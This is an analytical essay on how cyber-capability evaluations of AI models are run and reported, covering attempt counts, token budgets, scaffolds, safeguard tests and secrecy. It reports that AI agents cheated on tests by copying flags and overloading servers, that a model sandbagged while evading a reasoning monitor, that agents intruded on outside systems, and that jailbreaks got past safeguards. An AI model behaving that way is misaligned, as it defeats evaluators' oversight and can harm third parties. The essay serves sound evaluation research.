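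Meta's policy sets such a threshold for compromising a company network and another for automatically finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them. Code World Model solved one of Meta's 12 exploit-writing tasks and compromised none of the practice machines. Meta could have argued from these results alone that the model was far below both thresholds, with the caveat that the tests allowed few tools and little time. That argument would hold up better over time than a comparison with other models.

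The post *It was in the system card* argues that the published measurements of Anthropic's models were correct and specific, but that nobody had connected them to decisions about how to contain the models during testing. Scores can matter even before release, because the developer's own staff are the first people to give the model tools. OpenAI says it tightened its controls on training and testing after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. When it later decided that Astra might be Critical, it paused internal work that did not meet its new requirements.

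### Evidence about safeguards

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. The next month, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, it extended its cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. By the time it published Astra's card on 3 September, it had decided that the model met the Critical threshold.

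These decisions change what a developer has to prove in its report. If the developer says its model can't carry out serious attacks, readers need to know whether the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed, because weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. Once the developer concedes that the model can carry out such attacks, readers need to know whether the safeguards will prevent misuse and whether anyone tried hard enough to defeat them, since poor safeguards look secure when they are weakly tested.

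The seven questions still apply, but to the people attacking the safeguards. Readers need to know who they were, what access and time they had, and what counted as a success. In *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the release, OpenAI promised to be open about the remaining risks. The Astra card partly fulfils that promise.

OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock prohibited help while leaving the model's hacking skill intact. OpenAI measured the remaining skill with ExploitBench, so the same benchmark tested both capability and safeguards.

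OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The searches had access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and to OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. One part of this work used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. OpenAI says it added mitigations and continues to test them.

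OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks it found or how much effort each one took, so readers can't estimate what a determined attacker without that privileged access would need. It also doesn't say how long the outside testers had, and finding nothing in a week would be much weaker evidence than finding nothing in several months. The card is a public summary of an internal report that contains more, including details that OpenAI considers useful to attackers.

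OpenAI also relaxes its safeguards for approved security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For them, Astra's completion rate rises from 2.4% to 92% for requests to write proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks on systems. Astra completes only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests that go beyond the programme's purpose. Much of the protection therefore depends on checking who gets into the programme and keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI describes its identity checks and security requirements, and lists stolen accounts among its threats, but it reports no test of whether an impostor could get in.

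A model might also attack something nobody asked it to. OpenAI treats this as a separate risk and relies on training and a monitor to address it. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that it may miss misbehaviour or react only after the harm is done.

Some of OpenAI's findings cast doubt on capability tests. Its researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on the WMDP questions and to hide what it was doing. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

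Astra did this only when instructed to, and OpenAI rated it Critical anyway, so deliberate underperformance can't have kept it from that rating. The finding matters more for a future model that scores just below a threshold. Outside testers may see even less of a model's reasoning than OpenAI does. When AISI tested Astra in long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing. AISI had intended to use these summaries to monitor the model during cyber evaluations.

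Developers of downloadable models have much less to report about safeguards. Reflection commissioned the security company Gray Swan to attack Beam's refusals with an automated system, which made up to 200 attempts at each of 100 harmful or dual-use cyber scenarios. Single attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could get past the refusals in most scenarios. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, and Reflection cannot monitor them or close their accounts. The case for releasing such a model therefore depends almost entirely on the capability tests, including the settings and attempt counts that Reflection left out.

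## How unreported test settings change a score

Settings like the ones Reflection left out can greatly raise or lower the same model's score. Evaluators decide how many attempts the model gets, how many tokens it can use, which scaffold it runs in, whether it can access the internet and whether its safety filters are on. Researchers have measured most of these effects.

### Attempts

*LLM agents security duality* lists two very different results for GPT-4o on 3CB, a solve rate of 73% and coverage of all 15 challenges. The solve rate is an average over attempts, while coverage apparently counts every challenge that the model solved at least once, including rce, which it solved only once.

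Simple arithmetic explains the gap. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and one try has no effect on the next. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so its chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Solve rate per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 228 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 46% | 99.9% |
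| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

The last three columns match the smallest, median and largest numbers of runs in *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, and 3% was the overall solve rate on its bashhist challenge. Under the team's one-success rule, two models with the same true 3% solve rate could get opposite verdicts. The team would probably have called a model incapable after 10 runs, but would almost certainly have called it capable after 228.

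Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense for an attacker who develops an exploit on her own copy of a program, because she can fail thirty times without anyone noticing. On a monitored network, she may lose her initial access after one failed attempt, so the average solve rate better reflects her chances.

Her costs also matter. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives an average cost of about $10 per run, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. At a solve rate of 3%, she would need about 33 attempts on average, which would cost about $330 per success. Hard tasks probably cost more per run than the average, but she may still be able to afford enough attempts to succeed when the solve rate looks negligible in a table.

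Readers need the results for each task to convert a benchmark's score from one counting rule to the other, because the formula doesn't work on an average. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest would average 50% with one attempt per task and still score 50% with ten. A model with an even chance on every task would also average 50% with one attempt, but ten attempts would raise its score to 99.9%.

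### What ten runs can establish

An average over attempts has its own problem, which is that testers rarely run enough of them. Statisticians express the resulting uncertainty as a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, with *q* = *s*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

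The interval contains the true solve rates reasonably compatible with the result. It runs from 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10, and from 31% to 83% for 6 in 10.

These were the results of the earlier and newer versions of Mythos Preview on the 32-step range. AISI reported the newer version's six completions in May 2026. The intervals overlap heavily, so these twenty runs alone don't establish that the newer version is better, let alone twice as good. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version may well be better, and its success on a second range supports that.

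A model that scores zero may also still be capable of succeeding, especially if it was tested only a few times. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the 32-step attack in ten attempts, but its true success rate could be up to 28%. Academic studies often use even fewer runs. Happe and Cito found a median of five per model in the papers they reviewed, and a model that fails all five could have a true success rate as high as 43%.

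Testers would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of telling a true solve rate of 30% from one of 60%. With AISI's budget of 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, that could mean 4 billion tokens per model. Few evaluators will pay for this every time, so the longest and most realistic tests will probably have wide intervals. These intervals also cover only random variation between runs. A thousand runs on one range would give a precise solve rate for that range, but they wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network.

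### Tokens, turns and time

Evaluators cap the length of a run because long runs are expensive and because, until recently, a higher cap made little difference. Agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes, so they mostly wasted the extra tokens.

AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true by running parts of their private test suites on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. For these long runs, AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed their history to fit more of it into the model's context window, and Irregular did something similar. The recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

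AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Raising a small budget is therefore informative and takes few extra tokens, but the number needed for each further gain grows quickly.

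The effect is larger when evaluators express capability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses 80% reliability. When AISI raised the budget on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

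The larger token budget also made progress look faster. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

In May, AISI said the longest task in the suite was 12 hours long. Unless it has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted.

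A token cap affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task rose with human completion time. No model completed the 32-step range, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours, on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5-million cap, every model would have scored zero on that range, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that none of them could carry out a long attack.

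AISI describes the relationship between human time and tokens as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow with human time in this way, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs between 18 and 60 times as many tokens. AISI's illustration is much steeper, with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, so it isn't a reliable basis for working out a token budget.

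A larger token budget doesn't always raise a score. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so a higher cap could hardly have improved their scores. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. If so, hacking is one of the activities where a low cap makes scores understate ability the most.

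*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a flat curve can also mislead, because the plateau may come from a cap on turns or a time limit instead of from the model. An agent with 100 million tokens but only 30 turns will run out of turns long before tokens, and its score will look as though more tokens made no difference. Readers therefore need to know every limit on a run and which one stopped it.

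The small sample behind the earlier Mythos Preview's 3-out-of-10 result leaves an interval of 11% to 60% for its solve rate, and that interval applies only to a budget of 100 million tokens. The model's performance on the ranges was still improving at that budget, and AISI expected further gains beyond it, so its solve rate with a larger budget would probably be higher.

Irregular has proposed choosing a token limit by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes and repeating the calculation for different budgets. The cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on difficult challenges. The lowest point shows the budget at which an attacker pays the least per success. But a government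 or a wealthy criminal group might be willing to pay far more than that for a single success, so a risk assessment sometimes needs to test larger budgets.

### The scaffold's share of the result

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much of a result can come from the software around a model. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and searched it with agents built on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, small enough to run on a laptop.

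The full pipeline gave the model a lot of help. Handwritten search patterns marked suspicious code, and agents with different roles then had to cite particular lines. The pipeline then ran the program with many malformed inputs, starting from a collection the researchers had written by hand, and a memory-checking tool recorded any crash. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

The researchers then removed the search patterns, the hand-written inputs and a step that corrected the labels on the findings. They gave credit only when the model itself cited the right line or wrote an input that crashed the program:

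| Setup | Planted flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 of 9 |
| Without the hand-built parts, by cited line | 2 of 9 |
| Without the hand-built parts, by crash | 0 of 9 |

The model's inputs failed because some contained placeholder text and others contained the name of a constant from the source code instead of its value. Even in the full pipeline, the only flaw credited to the model's citations was one that another component had already found.

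The score of nine out of nine is weak evidence of how the pipeline would do on other targets. Riegler and colleagues had refined the pipeline over five versions against these same nine flaws, and they present the experiment as a case study of one target. They argue that the gap between nine and zero is still meaningful because the model and the program stayed the same. They are mostly right, but the scoring rule also changed, because the full pipeline got credit for whatever any of its parts found. Running the conventional tools without the model would be a more direct check. If they found eight or nine of the flaws, the model would have contributed almost nothing.

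The experiment can't show how much a scaffold adds to a strong model, which might find the flaws without any help. Riegler and colleagues cite another study on that question. On 89 computer-terminal tasks, pass rates for one fixed model ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. These were not specifically hacking tasks, and some of the spread may come from differences in how many tokens the scaffolds used. Still, the 60-point range is much larger than most differences between leading models. Even small choices can matter, as the 24.7-point effect of message format on GPT-4o in 3CB showed.

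If an unreported scaffold accounts for most of the score, readers will give the model too much credit. If it is poor, they will underestimate what somebody else could do with the same model. Riegler and colleagues conclude that a developer's result is a lower bound, because outsiders may have better tools, more computing power or better ideas. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by many governments, notes that outsiders have got better results from models than pre-release tests did. In an extreme case, other researchers raised the score on one set of cyber tests from 5% to 100%.

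Evaluators can measure the effect of a test setting by changing one part of the setup at a time. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, a free software package, lets them create variants of a test with different instructions or tools. It also encourages them to check that a task can be solved before they use it. Without this check, they could mistake a broken task for a weak model, since both can produce a score of zero.

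### Scores that models did not earn

Scoring errors can also raise a result. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' software read the names of the planted flaws from comments in the source code and reported a perfect score. The researchers had written that faulty step, but agents can find similar shortcuts on their own.

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a review of cheating by AI agents in the centre's own tests. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, so that the result no longer measures the intended skill. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. It covers both looking up an answer that the agent shouldn't have and satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task.

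CAISI had several language models review the logs of past runs for cheating. Each model had the intended solution to the task and rated its confidence that the run contained cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5, and people checked every successful one.

CAISI found four Cybench runs in which an agent had solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents had to exploit a particular known flaw and prove it by causing an effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Several models overloaded the server instead of exploiting the flaw, and the grader accepted this because the server had stopped responding.

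Models cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench runs. The 0.3% is an average over all the models, most of which never cheated successfully, so the effect on a single model's score can be much larger. On a 40-task benchmark with one attempt per task, three flags obtained by cheating would add 7.5 percentage points. The CVE-Bench cases also clustered on a few badly protected tasks. Readers therefore can't correct a published score by subtracting an average cheating rate.

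Some of these shortcuts would work for a real attacker, since someone who wants to take a server offline may not care which method succeeds. But a small test server is much easier to overload than a large company's website, so overloading the test server is poor evidence that the model is dangerous and no evidence that it could exploit the intended flaw.

CAISI found failed attempts to cheat far more often than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. Failed attempts don't inflate a score and may even lower it when turns are limited, because an agent that uses turns on guesses has fewer left for the challenge.

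CAISI ran these tests for other purposes and discovered the cheating only when it later reviewed the logs. Earlier scores from public challenges deserve some suspicion if the agent had internet access and nobody has reviewed the runs. Outsiders can review them only if the evaluator publishes the logs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. After people discovered that agents could see future versions of the code, they used published logs to check how much this had affected the rankings. For a private cyber test, readers depend entirely on the evaluator to make such checks.

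Unclear rules make the problem worse. CAISI's instructions originally did not tell agents not to look up solutions in Cybench, or require them to use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench. If one model treats an unclear rule as permission and another does not, the scores partly measure how the models interpret instructions. CAISI has since rewritten the rules to let an agent download and study the target's source code, as human researchers often do, but not look up an exploit or overload the server.

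More recent models still try to cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported attempts by every model it analysed. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates count attempts, whether or not the agent succeeded, so they can't be compared with CAISI's percentages. They also aren't precise enough to rank all the models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, and the 95% interval of 11% to 18% includes the measured rates of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

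Evaluators can't find these cases just by asking the model. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cases.

AISI says that people review the runs behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat. This review makes its scores more trustworthy than unreviewed ones, though reviewers can miss cheating. AISI also notes that cheating significantly affected an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

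### Refusals, filters and network access

Testers can turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it could do for someone who bypasses them. If they leave the safeguards on, they measure what the model will do for a user who asks in a particular way.

If the tester counts refusals as failures, her score mixes the two questions together. Let *r* be the share of attempts that the model refuses and *s* its solve rate on the rest. The score is then:

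(1 − *r*) × *s*

A model that refuses three quarters of the attempts and solves 80% of the others scores 20%, the same as a model that never refuses and solves 20%. If someone finds a way around the refusals, the first model's score could quadruple, assuming the tasks it refused were no harder than the rest, while the second model's score wouldn't change. The o1 models' poor results on 3CB could likewise reflect refusals or a lack of skill.

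Refusals are easy to miss in a table of scores but visible in the logs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists refusals and faults in tool use among the quality issues that reviewing runs can reveal. An evaluator who counts refusals separately can report *r* and *s* instead of their product.

"Safeguards off" can mean several things. A developer can supply a helpful-only version, or it can keep the ordinary model and switch off the classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous activity. With only the classifiers off, the model itself may still refuse requests. Approved users may get another version, as in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. A score from one version doesn't automatically apply to the others, and readers can't tell which version was tested if a report says only that the tester had "special access".

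Testers face a similar choice about network access. Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model. CAISI has also seen agents go online for legitimate reasons, such as to install software, consult documentation and look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography puzzles. But internet access also lets an agent download a solution. CAISI now limits agents in cyber tests to installing software and visiting a list of approved sites, which removes most of the opportunity to cheat but makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

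AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes cyber ranges with more permissive settings. AISI deliberately left the internet open and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the most that the models could do. Ordinary customers don't get models in this configuration, so the results don't show what those customers could achieve. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

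Incidents that AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July and August 2026 showed that agents in cyber tests could affect real systems and people outside the test. Evaluators therefore need to check how isolated a test is and report what they find, both for safety and because outside access changes what the test measures.

Even experienced evaluators can be unaware that their settings differ. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use, and CAISI discovered the difference during its review only by reading logs that the other evaluators had published.

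## Why evaluators withhold details

CAISI could compare its settings with other evaluators' only because those evaluators had published their logs. Many researchers publish much less and don't explain why. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers whose authors had built AI hacking agents. The researchers released their code for 39% of the papers and only their prompts for another 11%. For just 7%, they said they had withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. For the other 43%, they didn't say whether the code was available.

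The audit leaves out benchmarks and developers' model reports, so its percentages may not hold for them. But it shows that withholding details is poor evidence of caution. Authors who released code or prompts acknowledged the risk of misuse more often than those who released neither (70% versus 44%).

When evaluators give a reason for withholding details, it usually applies to only some of them. Readers need eight details in particular: the text of the tasks, their solutions, the scaffold's code, the transcripts of the runs, the budget, the number of attempts, a human baseline, and the decision rule (the result that would have changed the evaluator's judgement).

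### Misuse and unpatched flaws

An attacker can use a scaffold against real targets, but has little use for a deliberately vulnerable web shop. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that criminals have used open-source AI hacking tools in real attacks. The maker of one such tool, HexStrike-AI, held back parts of it for fear of helping attackers.

Evaluation transcripts can contain working attack code. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tests general-purpose coding agents on deliberately vulnerable targets. The researchers released their scaffold, its configuration, a table of every attempt and a few redacted transcripts, but withheld the full logs to avoid publishing a collection of attack code. Readers can recalculate the scores, but they have to trust that the chosen transcripts are typical.

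The case for secrecy is strongest when a test uses flaws that nobody has fixed yet, but it lasts only until they are fixed. While building *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find flaws in mobile apps, researchers discovered 23 unreported vulnerabilities. They published the scaffold, the 13 app environments and the 495 automatic checks that detect a successful attack. They released only five of the vulnerabilities they had found as test tasks, all five already public, and promised to add others as the fixes came out.

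Evaluators can disclose most of a test's settings even when the test uses unpatched flaws. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had agents attack and repair software containing flaws that the team had reported privately to the makers. They refer to the programs by labels such as "ENV-A" and withhold the test inputs and detailed scoring rules. But they report the three-hour limit, the exact version of each scaffold, and how many runs they discarded and why.

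Withholding the scoring rules does make results harder to interpret. In one environment, agents averaged 0.603 for attack and 0.083 for repair on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit. Without the rules, readers can't tell how close an agent had to get to a working attack to score 0.603.

### Contamination

Once a task is public, later models may be trained on it, and agents may find its solution online. Zhang and colleagues point to an early sign of the training problem in NYU CTF Bench. Claude 3 beat the median human score on challenges from the 2022 finals but scored zero on those from 2023, which came after its training data ended. This evidence covers only one model and two competitions, and the 2023 challenges may have been harder.

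In a larger comparison, *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live hacking competitions, whose challenges nobody could have seen before. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best models. They solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of the old ones in NYU CTF Bench. Differences in difficulty could again explain some of the gap.

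A second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the challenges the same. The researchers told an agent to ignore anything it already knew about them and rely on its own reasoning. Across two models, the number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the agent's success probably came from remembered solutions.

I find this only mildly convincing. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten.

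There is much better evidence that agents look up answers. When the team gave the agent a web search tool, its solve rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one run, it installed a public software package for the benchmark that contained every flag, and printed the one it needed.

Evaluators should treat task text and solutions separately. They can publish a task and keep its flag private. This helps only if the task is original, because players have often posted their solutions to tasks from old competitions.

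*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,435 attempts by six recent models at public challenges and found less recall than these results might suggest. In 127 cases, the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning. Reviewers judged that the model had worked out the flag in 115 of these cases and remembered it in nine. However, this method doesn't detect remembered techniques, so a model that recalled a published solution and then carried out every step would look as if it had solved the challenge itself.

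Contamination is therefore a good reason to keep some original tasks and their solutions private, even though nobody has measured its effect precisely. Live competitions are an alternative, since evaluators can publish everything afterwards. But later models can't take the same test under the same conditions, as they could with a suite that stays private.

Evaluation tasks may not stay private for very long. An evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to those servers with every run. Private data can also leak by accident. According to Heldt and colleagues, OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset during the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

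### The argument over open release

Security researchers have argued about publishing attack tools since the 1990s. Some governments also control the export of intrusion software (Happe, Cito and Wachter, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). A 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added such software to its list of controlled goods.

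Zhang and colleagues published Cybench's tasks, agent and run details, and gave the fullest defence of doing so. They concede that release could speed up the development of stronger hacking agents. Against this, they make several arguments:

- Criminals can get equivalent tools on the black market, so restrictions mostly hurt people who obey the law.
- Security staff already rely on open-source attack tools such as Metasploit, whose benefits far outweigh the harm.
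- Other teams had released similar agents and benchmarks, so one more would add little risk.
- Governments were considering regulation and needed evidence that they could examine.
- Other scientists can't reproduce a result if its code and data are secret.

They also noted that agents could not yet complete difficult tasks. That was true in August 2024, but the best models now find previously unknown flaws in real products, so the same argument no longer supports releasing a new agent.

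The argument about other teams has a different weakness, which is that every team can use it. If they all do, small additions can build up, as they can when developers judge each new model only against those already available.

Later work has given the most support to the argument that public release makes evaluations reproducible. *HackWorld* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on websites, repeats this argument. When Lee and colleagues reused NYU CTF Bench, they found faults, including missing files, in 26 of its 210 challenges. If the benchmark had been private, outsiders could not have found these faults, and its users might have mistaken broken challenges for hard ones. Heckel also complains that unpublished code makes studies of AI hacking agents hard to compare.

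In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-4 could exploit real, publicly known flaws when given a description of them. They told OpenAI before publishing, and the company asked them not to release their prompts. They agreed, but offered the prompts to people who asked. They defended leaving the prompts out as normal practice, since other papers on advanced models and security also omit details for ethical reasons.

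This arrangement protects against casual copying and still lets some researchers check the work, though the authors decide which ones. 3CB showed that message format can affect scores, so prompts also matter for reproducing them. I think the argument for withholding a working attack on unpatched software is stronger than the argument for withholding a prompt, because a competent attacker can write and test her own prompts with little effort.

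Evaluators who favor openness and those who withhold details agree on more than their choices suggest. *MobileCybench* cites Cybench as its model for releasing a benchmark, yet withholds its agents' exploits and logs. The 3CB team published most of its challenges and kept four private. Both objected to releasing particular files, and evaluators can publish a token budget without settling whether such files should be public.

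### Contractors, governments and companies

Some reasons for secrecy have more to do with the organisation than with the test. Contractors such as Irregular run private tests for developers, though Irregular says it keeps CyScenarioBench private to avoid contamination.

A contractor presumably also has a commercial motive, because a developer that could download its tests would have less need to hire it. That motive would justify withholding the tasks, but not the method. Irregular has itself described how FrontierCyber sets a starting position, checks success and estimates difficulty, and has promised a more detailed report.

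Governments may know things about attackers that they can't publish. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can rule out misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of a model. They add that outsiders can't easily judge whether evaluators meet this standard against hostile states, because information about those states' abilities is classified.

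A government institute might therefore be unable to fully explain why it considers a score dangerous. It could still publish the score it would act on and the number of attempts. This is an inference about what secrecy could justify, and it doesn't show that AISI or CAISI has withheld anything for this reason.

Competition between developers could explain why many details are withheld. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes what AI and security companies publish about finding flaws as heavily restricted and shaped by commercial interests. A company might reasonably withhold details of a scaffold it sells as part of a product. It might also worry that publishing a token budget would reveal its model's efficiency to rivals, but this can't be a serious obstacle, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their limits.

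Evidence from outside security suggests that developers often leave out evaluation settings for reasons unrelated to attackers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results from 635 AI benchmarks of many kinds. They checked for basic settings such as the prompt template, the token limit and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure.

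Where developers and outsiders had reported the same kind of result, the developers' records contained none of the settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%. Some settings may appear in a report's text but not in the database, so the real gaps could be smaller. Still, hiding a model's temperature setting would do little to stop a hacker, so habit, haste or competition would explain the omission better.

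Haste is a plausible reason for missing details, because developers write model reports to meet a release date. OpenAI published Astra's card less than four weeks after announcing that the model might be Critical, and has since updated it several times. Once a company has shown that it can update a card, a deadline excuses adding a detail late but not leaving it out. Until recently, no law required developers to publish such details, so a company that saw any advantage in withholding them had little to lose.

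### Which details each reason covers

The table shows the author's own judgement of which details each reason could justify withholding. It omits deadlines and the lack of a legal duty to disclose, because these help explain why evaluators withhold details but don't justify doing so.

| Reason | Task text and solutions | Scaffold code | Transcripts | Budget, attempts, human baseline | Decision rule |
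|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Sometimes | Sometimes | In part | No | No |
| Contamination | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Unpatched flaws | Until fixed | No | Until fixed | No | No |
| Contractor's private tests | Yes | If it is the contractor's | Yes | No | No |
| Classified knowledge | In part | No | In part | No | In part |
| Competition | No | Sometimes | In part | No | No |

Nothing in the table justifies withholding the budget, the number of attempts or the human baseline. Evaluators can publish these details while keeping the test private. AISI, for example, keeps its ranges private but reports the token limit, the number of attempts and an estimate of how long a human would need.

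Withholding the decision rule is more debatable. A developer might stop trying to improve a score once it gets close to the threshold, but secrecy only makes this harder for outsiders to notice, since the developer knows the threshold either way. A more serious worry is that a future model could learn a published threshold in training and deliberately score below it. That model would already be trying to deceive its evaluators, which is a much bigger problem than the threshold being public.

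Transcripts are the hardest case because most of the reasons for withholding details apply to them, yet they are also very informative. Milner and colleagues used them to check whether agents had attacked the target before getting the flag. Depending on the benchmark, the transcripts showed a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of the flags. When the team counted only those flags, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed.

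The lower scores are probably too strict, because they exclude flags that a model worked out by reasoning alone. The team also tried searching only the command that produced each flag for suspicious keywords. This search matched 28.2% of the flags backed by an exploit and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. Someone has to read the whole run to do that, so evaluators who keep transcripts private can't offer readers a short extract instead.

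### Selective reporting

Accurate figures can also mislead readers if the evaluator chooses which ones to publish. Suppose a model has a true solve rate of 30% on a task. A tester runs five sets of ten attempts, changing the prompt slightly between sets in ways that don't affect the true solve rate. If she publishes only the best of the five results, she will report a solve rate of 47% on average, or 14% if she publishes only the worst.

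Both figures would come from real runs, and she could truthfully write "ten attempts" beside either. A confidence interval would not help, because the usual formula assumes she did not choose the result for being high or low. Readers would need to know she had made fifty attempts.

The error can go in either direction, because a developer benefits from the worst result if it wants to call its model safe and from the best if it wants to advertise the model's skill. A tester can also bias the result while believing that each of her decisions is reasonable. For example, she may respond to a surprisingly low score by looking for a bug, fixing something trivial and running the test again, but accept a surprisingly high score without checking it.

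Developers can also leave out whole tests. If a developer runs eight benchmarks and publishes only the five on which its model looks harmless, the report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Similarly, readers of OpenAI's account of Astra's attacks on two real products don't know how many products it tried.

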